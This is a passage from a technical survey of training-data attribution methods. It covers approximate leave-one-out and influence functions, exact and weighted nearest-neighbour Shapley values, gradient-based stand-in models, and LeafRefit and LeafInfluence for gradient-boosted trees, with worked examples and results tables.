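The leverages add up to the number of parameters $p$, so their average over $n$ examples is $p/n$. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.01 and the correction hardly matters. With half as many parameters as examples, the average is 0.5, and the influence function typically predicts about half the true change in the parameters.

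In the classical theory, which assumes few parameters and many examples, the LOO influence of an example approaches a fixed function of that example alone. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) explains that when the numbers of parameters and examples are comparable, the influence also depends on all the other training examples. Cui derived how influence is then distributed across the training set for linear models with convex losses and Gaussian features. The result agreed well with a simulation of 8,000 examples and 4,000 parameters, and it suggests that influential examples tend to lie near the boundary between the classes.

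### Approximate formulas for convex models

Most convex models have no exact formula, but a similar one comes close. Consider a linear model with a smooth convex loss and a smooth convex penalty on the parameters. Let $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ be the first and second derivatives of example $i$'s loss with respect to the model's prediction, and let $J$ be the Hessian of the total loss plus the penalty. The estimate of the parameters without example $i$, as given in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026), is

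$$\tilde\theta_{(i)}=\theta+\frac{J^{-1}x_i\,\ell_i'}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=\ell_i''\,x_i^\top J^{-1}x_i.$$

The formula comes from taking one step of Newton's method, starting from the trained parameters, on the loss without example $i$. Newton's method replaces the loss with a quadratic that has the same gradient and curvature at the starting point, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. The step needs the inverse Hessian of the loss without example $i$. In a linear model, each example adds curvature only in the direction $x_i$, so the Sherman–Morrison identity gives this inverse from the inverse Hessian of the full loss. The correction for removing the example then reduces to dividing by $1-h_i$.

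If the loss is quadratic, one step reaches the minimum. *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) notes that the formula is therefore exact for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. A version for the lasso, which penalises their absolute size and sets some to zero, is exact when removing the example leaves the sign of every coefficient unchanged. For other losses, the step is inexact only because the curvature changes between the old and new minima, and removing one example of many usually moves the minimum very little. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, which rules out the warm-start gap found in deep networks.

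The formula's accuracy is now fairly well understood. Earlier proofs assumed that the loss curves strongly upwards everywhere, but *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) assumes this only near the end of the Newton step. For logistic regression with Gaussian features, $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, where $p$ is small relative to $\sqrt n$, removing one random example gives an error in the parameters of about $p/n^2$ for the Newton step and $p^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters, the influence function's error would be roughly ten times the Newton step's.

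*Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II* (Bellec, 2026) covers models in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. It constructs a substitute for $J^{-1}$ that works even when the penalty has corners and so has no ordinary Hessian. It proves that the average squared gap between the approximate and exact predictions for deleted examples is at most a constant divided by $n$. The proof, which Bellec formalised in the proof checker Lean 4, assumes Gaussian features, a loss with bounded slope and a strongly convex penalty.

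Experiments on real features, which are not Gaussian, give similar results. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) fitted logistic regressions to fixed features of images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of each training set, refitted the model and compared the actual changes with the predictions. Influence functions usually underestimated the changes, while estimates with the leverage correction were close to the true values. On a set of dog and fish photographs with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples, influence functions became accurate only with a strong penalty on the parameters. On film reviews, the two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters, but their estimates diverged as the training set shrank.

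These experiments removed groups of examples, and a full Newton step needs a new matrix inversion for each group. The rescaled method avoids this by adding up the corrected estimates for single examples, so it can be inaccurate when the examples overlap. If the point (3,6) appears twice in the small dataset above, the slope is 1.783. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.140, and removing both lowers it by 0.783, almost three times the sum of their separate effects. The proof of the rescaled method's accuracy assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions, which is false for two copies.

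### Exact Shapley values for nearest neighbours

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for exact Shapley values in a classifier where the $K$ training examples nearest to the query vote on its label.

They first define how well a subset $S$ of the training data does on a query. Let $m_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the query's correct label and 0 otherwise. The score $v(S)$ is the number of matches among the $K$ nearest examples in $S$, divided by $K$. It takes the place of the loss in the general definition of the Shapley value, except that a higher score is better. With the examples numbered from nearest to farthest, and at least $K$ of them, the values are

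$$s_n=\frac{m_n}{n},\qquad s_i=s_{i+1}+\frac{m_i-m_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inwards, comparing two adjacent examples at each step. The difference between their Shapley values is the average difference in score when one or the other joins a random subset of the remaining data. If the subset already contains $K$ examples nearer than both, neither affects the score, so the difference is zero. Otherwise, exchanging one for the other changes the score by $(m_i-m_{i+1})/K$, whatever else the subset contains. Under the Shapley weighting, the subset is equally likely to contain any number of the $i-1$ nearer examples, from 0 to $i-1$, so the chance that it contains fewer than $K$ of them is $\min(K,i)/i$.

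Suppose that $K=1$ and there are three training examples whose labels match, differ and match, from nearest to farthest:

$$s_3=\tfrac13,\qquad s_2=\tfrac13-\tfrac12=-\tfrac16,\qquad s_1=-\tfrac16+1=\tfrac56$$

The values sum to 1, which is the score of the full training set. Listing the six possible orders of arrival confirms them. The nearest example raises the score by 1 in every order except the one where only the third example arrives before it. The second example lowers the score in one order, when it arrives after the third and before the nearest, and changes nothing in the others. The third example raises the score only when it arrives first, which happens in two of the six orders.

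The computation takes time of order $n\log n$ per query, most of it spent sorting the distances. For several queries, each example's value is its average over the queries. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on datasets of up to 10 million examples and found the exact method up to a thousand times faster than estimating the values from random orderings.

They also gave a faster approximation for classifiers. Distant examples have values close to zero, so finding only the nearest $K$ or $1/\varepsilon$ examples, whichever is more, is enough to keep the error to at most $\varepsilon$. A hashing method can find them without sorting the whole dataset. On 10 million photographs, this was 4.6 times faster than the exact calculation, but it can be slower when the permitted error is small.

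Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, corrected how the score treats subsets with fewer than $K$ examples. The original definition still divides by $K$ for these subsets, although a real classifier would divide by the number of examples that vote. They divided by that number instead and gave the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. The new recursion takes as long as the old one and was better at finding wrong labels on most of their datasets. In the example above, with two possible classes, the values become 2/3, −1/3 and 1/6. They now sum to 1/2, because the empty set already scores 1/2. The old and new values are both exact, but for different definitions of the score.

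### Threshold and weighted neighbours

*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) changes the classifier so that every training example within a fixed distance of the query votes. Whether an example is close enough no longer depends on the other training examples, so the method doesn't need to sort them. Each Shapley value can be computed from three counts: the size of the dataset, the number of neighbours within the threshold and the number of those with the correct label. The running time is proportional to $n$, and on large datasets the method was about 30 per cent faster than the original KNN-Shapley. It found wrong labels about as well as the original on 13 datasets. The main purpose was privacy, since adding noise to three counts is easier than adding it to a recursion.

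Many practical classifiers give nearer neighbours more weight, which makes the calculation much harder. A weighted average divides by the total weight of the neighbours, which differs from subset to subset. Jia and colleagues had to go through the possible sets of neighbours, which takes time of order $n^K$. In *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024) avoided the division by scoring only whether the predicted class is correct, which depends on which class has more weight. They also rounded the weights to $W$ levels. These changes reduced the problem to counting subsets, which takes time of order $WK^2n^2$.

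*Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) shows how to compute exact Shapley values despite the division. Let $A$ be the total weight of the voting neighbours, and let $R$ be the sum of each neighbour's weight times the difference between its label and the query's. The prediction error is $R/A$, and the squared error is $R^2/A^2$. Subsets with the same $A$ have the same denominator, so their squared errors can be added together. With rounded weights, there are at most $KW+1$ different totals. For each total, the algorithm stores only the number of subsets, the sum of $R$ and the sum of $R^2$, which are enough to update the results when another neighbour is added. It also builds one table from all the training examples and removes each example in turn, instead of building a separate table for each.

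The table compares how much computation each method needs for one query. The figures in the last column leave out constant factors and are for 100,000 examples, five neighbours and eight weight levels.

| Classifier or regression | Order of time | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Examples within a threshold | $n$ | 100,000 |
| $K$ nearest, equal votes | $n\log n$ | 1.7 million |
| Weighted, going through sets of neighbours | $n^K$ | $10^{25}$ |
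| Weighted, predicted class only | $WK^2n^2$ | 2 trillion |
| Weighted, Lyu and Peng | $WK^2n$, after sorting | 20 million |

In Lyu and Peng's tests, a query with 100,000 training examples took 8.5 seconds. They also have a version that needs no rounding and keeps the error below a chosen limit. However, exact calculation is #P-hard if the score uses the absolute error instead of the squared error and $K$ may be as large as the training set, even when all votes are equal. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

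Exact values were clearly better than random sampling for ranking training examples. Lyu and Peng gave a sampling method the same computing time as the exact one and compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 10 queries, $\tau$ fell from 0.93 for 150 training examples to 0.34 for 100,000. However, the sampled values were just as good at finding examples whose labels had been deliberately altered. Removing the most or least valuable examples and refitting the model also showed no clear difference between the methods. Exact values are therefore useful when the ranking itself matters, for example in dividing a payment among data owners, but they may be no better than sampled values for cleaning data.

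### Whether the Shapley value suits the purpose

LOO also has an exact formula for nearest neighbours. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives it as $(m_i-m_{K+1})/K$ for the $K$ nearest examples and zero for all the others. In the example with three points, the LOO scores are 1, 0 and 0, while the Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. LOO seems the better choice for explaining the current prediction, since neither of the last two examples had a vote. The third example's Shapley value of 1/3 reflects smaller training sets in which the nearer examples are missing, which is useful to someone who does not yet know which other data they will have. Jia, Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Shapley value correctly predicts which of any two examples would help more when added to a random dataset. LOO can do this only for the $K$ nearest.

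The Banzhaf value is a compromise that gives equal weight to every subset of the other data, rather than to every subset size, as the Shapley value does. In the same example, it gives 3/4, −1/4 and 1/4. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) calculates it exactly in $O(nK^2)$ time when all neighbours' votes count equally. The paper reports that examples distant from the test point can have Shapley values far from zero, whereas more of the training set has Banzhaf values at or near zero.

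Choosing a training set is harder for any such score. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, argue that picking the examples with the highest Shapley values can do no better than picking at random. A dataset of $n$ examples has $2^n$ subsets, each with its own score, and the Shapley value reduces these scores to $n$ numbers. Very different sets of scores can therefore produce the same Shapley values. Two copies of an example, either of which is enough for a score of 1, have Shapley values of ½ each. So do two different examples that score 1 together and 0 alone. Discarding one of the copies leaves the score at 1, but discarding one of the two different examples lowers it to 0.

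The proofs in this section also apply only to the models they describe, so experiments are needed to show whether nearest-neighbour scores are a good guide to the influence of training data on a neural network.

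## Experiments that use a simple model to stand in for a complex one

One way to score the training data of a deep network is to compute influence in a simpler model. This involves running the training examples and queries through a network to get features, fitting a simple model to those features, and using the simple model's influence scores for the deep network. Other stand-ins include TREX, a kernel model used in place of an ensemble of decision trees, and text encoders trained to find the likely sources of a language model's output.

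Scores from a stand-in can be useful even if they don't match the influence of training examples on the complex model. For example, a wrongly labelled photograph is likely to harm almost any image classifier, so scores from one classifier can help to clean the data for another. Good results on such a task therefore don't show that the two models depend on their training data in the same way. Checking that requires retraining the complex model.

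A stand-in with fixed features also leaves out any influence that training examples have on the features. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia and colleagues say that the features should therefore come from a network trained on a different dataset. *FW-Shapley* (2025) instead takes them from the network under study and keeps them fixed for every subset of the training data.

### Nearest neighbours on pretrained features

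Jia and colleagues applied the exact recursion for nearest-neighbour Shapley values, mostly to features from MobileNet, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet. For data other than images, they used the features supplied with the dataset. They compared the scores with Ghorbani and Zou's two approximations, leave-one-out scores from both retraining and the nearest-neighbour model, and random choice.

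| Task | Models and data | Result for nearest-neighbour Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels | Convolutional network on clothing images, naive Bayes on text messages, logistic regression on flowers | Best on all three |
| Removing watermarks | Logistic regression, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 on digits, objects and faces | Best or level with the best, after a change to the score for one type of watermark |
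| Summarising a dataset | Small network on census data, ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet | Slightly behind both of Ghorbani and Zou's methods on census data, which did not finish on Tiny ImageNet |
| Acquiring new data | Handwritten digits, Tiny ImageNet | Best on both |
| Domain adaptation | Logistic regression and ResNet-18 on digits from different sources | Best in all three transfers |

A watermark here is a set of marked training examples that lets an owner check whether a model learned from them. Some watermarks add the same pattern, such as the word "TEST", to many images and give them all one label. Others are unusual images with assigned labels. Scores averaged over the validation set did not separate the unusual images from ordinary ones, so Jia and colleagues ranked each training image by its highest score on any validation image. Unlike an abstract picture, an ordinary digit should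 help the model classify at least one validation digit.

To choose new data, the researchers scored a small training set and trained a random forest to predict an example's score from its features. They then added the new examples with the highest predicted scores. In the digit experiment, they started with 100 images and added noise to half of them.

For domain adaptation, they scored 1,000 MNIST digits by how much each helped to classify digits from another collection, USPS. They then retrained a logistic regression on only the digits with positive scores. Its accuracy on USPS rose from 31.7 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 44.9 per cent for the full version of Ghorbani and Zou's method and 37.4 per cent for nearest-neighbour LOO. Selecting digits by LOO scores from retraining lowered accuracy to 29.4 per cent. From USPS to MNIST, the two Shapley methods were almost level, at 29.8 and 29.55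 per cent.

The nearest-neighbour method had a much larger advantage in speed. It needs one pass through the feature extractor and a sort for each query, and it was several orders of magnitude faster than competing methods for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both of Ghorbani and Zou's methods and LOO by retraining did not finish within three hours on two of the watermark experiments, or within 24 hours on the 95,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet. Some of the nearest-neighbour method's wins are therefore only over nearest-neighbour LOO and random choice.

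The results hardly changed when Jia and colleagues took the features from four other image networks. That is convenient for cleaning data, but it also suggests that the scores depend more on the data than on any particular network.

### Stand-ins built from a network's gradients

A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't learn in the way that a network does. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, use a closer stand-in for fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained network on a particular task. Like TRAK, the stand-in treats the network's output as linear in the parameters and uses gradients as features, which is reasonable if fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. The dot product of two gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one example would change the output on the other:

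$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the pretrained parameters. The stand-in for a network fine-tuned on the subset $S$ predicts

$$f_S(x)=K(x,S)\,K(S,S)^{-1}\,Y_S,$$

where $Y_S$ contains the labels. Their method, FreeShap, calculates the kernel once for all pairs of examples and takes the relevant rows and columns for each subset. It therefore estimates Shapley values without any fine-tuning, although it still has to average over random orderings of the training set, usually 200.

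Wang and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels in four text datasets and tried to find the changed labels using the language models BERT and RoBERTa. FreeShap found them sooner than influence functions, TracIn and representer points in seven of the eight experiments and did about as well in the other. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the networks, accuracy fell faster with FreeShap's scores than with those of the other methods.

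Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, take the gradients at the trained parameters instead and use the kernel in a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The variance of its prediction for a query $q$, given training data $D$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, is

$$v_D=K(q,q)-K(q,D)\,\big(K(D,D)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}K(D,q).$$

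The influence of a set $S$ is the increase in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, when the set is removed:

$$I(S,q)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{v_{D\setminus S}}{v_D}$$

This formula scores groups directly. Suppose the training set is two copies of the query, and both $K(q,q)$ and $\sigma^2$ are 1. The variance is 1/3 with both copies, 1/2 with one and 1 with neither. Removing one copy therefore has an influence of 0.20, and removing both has an influence of 0.55, which is more than the sum of their separate effects.

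The formula does not use the labels. An example gets credit for reducing uncertainty about the query even if it pushes the prediction in the wrong direction, so the score is never negative.

Finding the best set of a given size would mean trying every combination, so Tailor and colleagues add one example at a time. Another version of their method, called information gain, measures how much a set would reduce uncertainty if it were the only training data. For this version, adding examples one at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible score. A further approximation turns each step into a similarity search, which a vector database can do quickly.

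One experiment tested whether the entropy method could find planted causes in CIFAR-10. The researchers added a small pattern to the corner of 1 per cent of the training images and changed their labels to the next class. Each class had its own pattern and 50 altered images. For a test image with the same pattern, the entropy method's top 50 images included all the relevant ones. TRAK found under 1 per cent of them and an influence function about 6 per cent. The low-loss penalty may partly explain these results, since the network had learned the patterns almost perfectly.

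However, ranking images by the similarity of their last-layer features found 98.5 per cent of them. Any method that recognises similar images can therefore do well on this test, so the result doesn't show that the Gaussian process follows the network's training more closely than a simple similarity measure does.

### Comparisons with the complex model's own influence

Jia and colleagues checked their nearest-neighbour scores against Shapley values for a network with three hidden layers. They trained the network on 1,000 digits, some of them altered to fool classifiers, and tested it on 100 altered digits. They estimated the reference Shapley values with a sampling method that has a provable error bound. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.08. It rose to 0.22 when they sorted the examples into 100 groups by reference value and compared the group averages. The faster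 of Ghorbani and Zou's methods did worse, with correlations of 0.02 and about zero.

The dataset was unusual, and errors in the reference values would also lower the correlation. Still, the result gives little reason to treat nearest-neighbour scores as estimates of a network's own Shapley values, even though the scores are good at finding wrong labels.

FreeShap did much better in a similar check. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on subsets of 500 training examples and used random orderings to estimate Shapley values for 50 of the examples. The table gives the rank correlations with these values, averaged over three trials.

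| Dataset | FreeShap, 500 examples | One-pass training, 500 examples | FreeShap, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SST-2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Film reviews, MR | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Paraphrases, MRPC | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Entailment, RTE | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The datasets had to be small because 200 orderings of 500 examples can require 100,000 fine-tuning runs. Sampling noise also affects these reference values, and Wang and colleagues think it explains some of the decline at 1,000 examples. They left nearest neighbours out of the comparison, so the gap between 0.08 and these figures may be partly due to the different tasks.

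Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, prove that a stand-in can make the same predictions as the complex model and still give different Shapley values. Shapley values depend on what a model would predict after training on each subset of the data, whereas its usual predictions come from training on the full dataset. Suppose two models each score 1 after training on the same two examples. The first needs only one example, and either will do, so each example has a Shapley value of ½. The second needs one particular example and ignores the other, so the values are 1 and 0.

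Shin and colleagues studied this while looking for a faster version of FreeShap. For kernel regression with squared error and a penalty on large weights, they prove that replacing the kernel $K$ with an approximation $L$ changes any Shapley value by at most

$$C\,\frac{1+\ln n}{n}\,\lVert K-L\rVert_2,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ depends on the size of the penalty and the kernel's largest value. A good copy of the kernel therefore gives similar Shapley values, but a good copy of the predictions need not.

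The method keeps only the kernel's dominant directions. It was up to 22 times faster than FreeShap at choosing training data, with accuracy at most 0.01 lower, although it was only 1.4 times faster in one experiment with the language model Llama 2. Keeping more directions brought the Shapley values closer to FreeShap's but did not consistently improve results at finding wrong labels or choosing useful data, so these tasks evidently don't require very accurate Shapley values.

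A stand-in can also be a trained network with a different architecture. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, considered someone who has the training data but can't inspect the model. They trained various networks on photographs of cats and dogs and computed TRAK scores in each one. They then used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare these scores with the outputs of the target, a ResNet-9, after retraining it on 50 random subsets.

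| Stand-in | Size relative to the target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same as the target | 1 | 0.32 |
| Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Smaller residual network | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

Logistic regression, the only model in the table with an accurate LOO formula, was among the worst stand-ins. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size. But ResNet-18 did worse than a plain convolutional network, so belonging to the same family isn't always enough. A three-layer version of a six-layer music generator was almost as good a stand-in as an exact copy (0.45 against 0.46), while a nine-layer version reached only 0.29.

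They also trained stand-ins to imitate the target's outputs, which made the outputs more similar but hardly changed the LDS. This fits Shin and colleagues' result, although their proof concerns Shapley values in kernel regression.

Tailor and colleagues ran deletion tests on the networks themselves. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they removed the same-class training images that a method ranked highest, retrained from scratch and checked whether the network now misclassified the test image. On clothing images, the three versions of their method caused more errors than every other method, however many images were removed. On CIFAR-10, TRAK did almost as well as theirs. On a text task with BERT and 50 queries, an influence function did best when few examples were removed. These tests show that the Gaussian process can find sets of examples that affect the network's predictions,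 but not that it correctly estimates the effect of each example.

### Scores from untrained networks

Zhang and colleagues also computed scores in networks with random parameters, to test whether a stand-in needs training at all. They tried four methods on logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron for handwritten digits, and on ResNet-9 for images of cats and dogs. TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero, and it found wrong labels better than chance. Its scores improved when they averaged over more random networks. Influence functions and TracIn gave a weaker signal, and representer points were close to random.

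Their explanation is that even a random network's gradients point towards lower loss, so examples whose loss is reduced by similar parameter changes have similar gradients. Some of the signal in TRAK must therefore come from the data and the architecture, not from anything the network has learned. A low but positive LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method has explained a trained model.

In one experiment with GPT-2, TRAK scores from the pretrained network predicted the fine-tuned model's behaviour at least as well as scores from the fine-tuned network, with an LDS of 0.18 compared with 0.16. Keeping the top 60 per cent of the training data by either set of scores gave a lower loss than keeping a random 60 per cent. These results give some support to FreeShap's use of gradients from before fine-tuning, though the experiment did not involve Shapley values.

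### Whether Shapley scores help to select data

Results on choosing training data are more mixed than those on finding wrong labels. Jia and colleagues used nearest-neighbour scores to discard 40 per cent of Tiny ImageNet without losing accuracy. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the 2 per cent of a set of film reviews with the highest FreeShap scores, accuracy rose by 19.5 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for a random 2 per cent. With 10 per cent of the reviews, the gains were 22.2 points for FreeShap and 15.3 for random choice. Influence functions did worse than random choice at both sizes.

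Tailor and colleagues found a similar problem on CIFAR-10. After training on 500 selected images, ResNet-9 reached an accuracy of 35.3 per cent with information gain, 30.8 with random selection and 15.7 with TRAK. Much of TRAK's poor result came from choosing too many images from the same classes. Requiring equal numbers from each class greatly improved the results of TRAK and the other competing methods, but they still did worse than information gain.

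Tian and colleagues also tested when Shapley values help in practice. Their theoretical objection was that different subset scores can produce the same Shapley values, but this concerns arbitrary scores and may not apply to scores from real models and data. On ordinary datasets without added noise, choosing the highest-valued examples was sometimes no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. It worked better when the data varied in quality, and it improved as they added more wrong labels. A wrong label tends to do harm whatever other data is present, so a single number is enough to identify it, whereas the value of a good example depends more on what else has been chosen.

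Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value $s_{i,v}$ for each training example $i$ and validation example $v$, instead of averaging over the validation set. It then builds up a selection $M$, adding at each step the training example that most increases

$$-\sum_{v}\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}s_{i,v}\Big).$$

Because of the exponential, further help with a validation example adds less to the score if the selection already covers that example. Suppose two training examples each have a value of 0.5 on one validation example and 0 on another, and a third has values of 0 and 0.4. Their averages are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, so ranking by the average selects the first two. With $\lambda=1$, that pair scores −1.37, while one of them together with the third scores −1.28. NASH therefore selects the second pair, which helps with both validation examples.

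Adding up training examples' values on a single validation example is justified by the assumption that each training example either never helps or never harms the prediction. Under this assumption, a model trained on a selection whose values add up to more than some threshold will probably predict that validation example correctly. Tian and colleagues found few violations of the assumption.

NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Shapley ranking at every selection size in the main experiments, which covered logistic regression, BERT and Llama 2. It also beat both when wrong labels were added. For the language models, the Shapley values were estimated with FreeShap, so a stand-in that only moderately matches a network's own Shapley values can still be good enough to choose its training data. NASH adds little computation, because calculating average accuracy already produces a result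 for each validation example. Once the Shapley values were available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples using 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds.

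## Retraining experiments on gradient-boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees are among the most widely used models for tabular data, such as medical or financial records. They are a good test of the conjecture because several estimators exploit the model's structure, and a small ensemble trains quickly enough for researchers to check the estimates on many queries. Boosting can also run without randomness, so that two runs on the same data produce the same model and small effects don't disappear in noise as they do in neural networks.

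### How boosting sets its leaf values

A decision tree sends each example through a series of splits, which are yes-or-no questions about its features, until it reaches a leaf. All examples in a leaf receive the same value. A boosted ensemble starts with a constant prediction, usually the average target in regression, and then adds one tree at a time.

Before each new tree, the training algorithm calculates two numbers for every training example $j$: the first derivative $g_j$ and the second derivative $h_j$ of its loss with respect to the current prediction. It chooses the splits and gives each leaf $\ell$ the value

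$$v_\ell=-\frac{\sum_{j\in\ell}g_j}{\sum_{j\in\ell}h_j+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is an optional penalty on large values. The prediction for every example in the leaf then moves by $\eta v_\ell$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the next tree starts from the new predictions. For half squared error, $\tfrac12(y-\hat y)^2$, the first derivative is $\hat y-y$ and the second is 1. Without a penalty, the leaf value is therefore the average residual, $y-\hat y$, of the examples in the leaf.

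Influence functions and TracIn rely on how the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Leaf values can change slightly, but as a training example loses weight, a split such as "age below 40" stays the same until another split becomes better, and then the tree changes abruptly. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) gives this as the reason Koh and Liang's method does not apply directly to trees.

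Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, assumed that removing one training example changes the leaf values but not the splits, so every remaining example stays in the same leaf of every tree. This fixed-structure assumption makes derivatives possible and saves time, because choosing splits is often the slowest part of training.

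### LeafRefit and LeafInfluence

LeafRefit applies the assumption literally. To score a training example, it goes through the trees in order. In each one, it removes the example from its leaf, recalculates the derivatives of all the other examples at their new predictions, and recomputes the leaf values. With $T$ trees and $n$ training examples, scoring the whole training set takes $O(Tn^2)$ time.

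LeafInfluence is the equivalent of an influence function for gradient-boosted trees. It calculates how fast each leaf value changes as a training example's weight changes and uses that rate to estimate the effect of removing the example.

Take a single leaf under half squared error, with two training examples whose targets are 2 and 6. The starting prediction stays at 3, the learning rate is 1 and there is no penalty. The residuals are −1 and 3, so the leaf value is 1 and the model predicts 4. Without the example whose target is 6, the leaf value would be −1. To get the first-order estimate, give that example a weight $w$:

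$$v(w)=\frac{-1+3w}{1+w},\qquad v'(1)=1$$

Reducing the weight from 1 to 0 at this rate lowers the leaf value from 1 to 0, so the estimated change is half the true change. LeafRefit gives the correct leaf value of −1.

This is the same error as in linear regression. An average is the least-squares fit of a single constant, so each of the $n_\ell$ examples in a leaf has a leverage of $1/n_\ell$, and the true change is the first-order estimate divided by $1-1/n_\ell$. The true change is therefore twice the estimate in a leaf with two examples, but only 5 per cent larger in a leaf with 20. The approximation is worst in small leaves, where single examples matter most.

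With more than one tree, an example can affect predictions in leaves that don't contain it. Suppose examples A, B and C have targets 2, 6 and 5, with the other settings as before. The first tree puts A and B in one leaf and C in another. The second puts A and C in one leaf and B in another.

| | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for A after the first tree | 4 | 2 |
| A's residual | −2 | 0 |
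| Prediction for C after the first tree | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the second tree's leaf for A and C | −1 | 0 |
| Final prediction for C | 4 | 5 |

Removing B changes the prediction for A, which changes A's residual, which in turn changes the leaf that A shares with C. LeafInfluence follows this cascade of changed predictions through a table of derivatives, $J$, in which $J_{ij}$ is how fast the current prediction for example $j$ changes with the weight of example $i$. For a leaf without a penalty,

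$$\frac{\partial v_\ell}{\partial w_i}=-\frac{\mathbb{1}[i\in\ell]\,(g_i+h_iv_\ell)+\sum_{j\in\ell}(h_j+k_jv_\ell)\,J_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in\ell}h_j}.$$

Here $k_j$ is the third derivative of the loss, which is zero for squared error. The first term in the numerator is the direct effect, which is present only if $i$ is in the leaf, and the second is the cascade. After each tree, LeafInfluence adds the new changes in leaf values, multiplied by the learning rate, to $J$. In the example, it estimates that removing B would raise the prediction for C by 0.5, half of the true change. The table $J$ has $n^2$ entries, so this method also takes time of order $Tn^2$.

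Sharchilev and colleagues offered several shortcuts. The simplest, SinglePoint, sets $J$ to zero and keeps only the direct effects. This reduces the time to order $Tn$, but B then appears to have no influence on C. An intermediate version follows the cascade only through the $k$ leaves where predictions have changed most so far. A large change in a leaf tends to cause more large changes in later trees, so a few leaves can account for most of the cascade.

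They tested all these versions on Adult, a census dataset, using the boosting library CatBoost. They drew 2,000 training examples whose removal changed at least one tree's structure and 2,000 whose removal did not. They then compared LeafRefit's ranking of training examples with the ranking from LOO retraining, and LeafInfluence's ranking with the one by true derivatives. The table gives scores for the top 100 places in each ranking, where 1 is perfect.

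| Leaves followed in each tree | LeafRefit, same structure | LeafRefit, changed structure | LeafInfluence, same structure | LeafInfluence, changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SinglePoint) | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 22 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 64 (all) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LeafRefit matches retraining perfectly when its assumption holds and very poorly when it doesn't. Examples that violate the assumption can't be rare, since there were at least 2,000 to draw from. LeafInfluence is exact in both groups because a sufficiently small change in weight never alters a split. But it estimates a derivative, so these scores don't show that it predicts the result of deleting an example.

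The methods also did well in two practical tests. Sharchilev and colleagues flipped 3,500 or 4,000 training labels in each of three datasets, and every version found the flipped labels almost as well as the best method, which simply ranked examples by the probability the model gave the opposite label. In another experiment, they removed 152 of the 169 readmitted patients aged 40 to 49 from Koh and Liang's hospital data. On average, every version then ranked the remaining 17 as by far the most helpful group for predictions about patients of that age. Neither test distinguishes the exact versions from the shortcuts.

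### BoostIn and TREX

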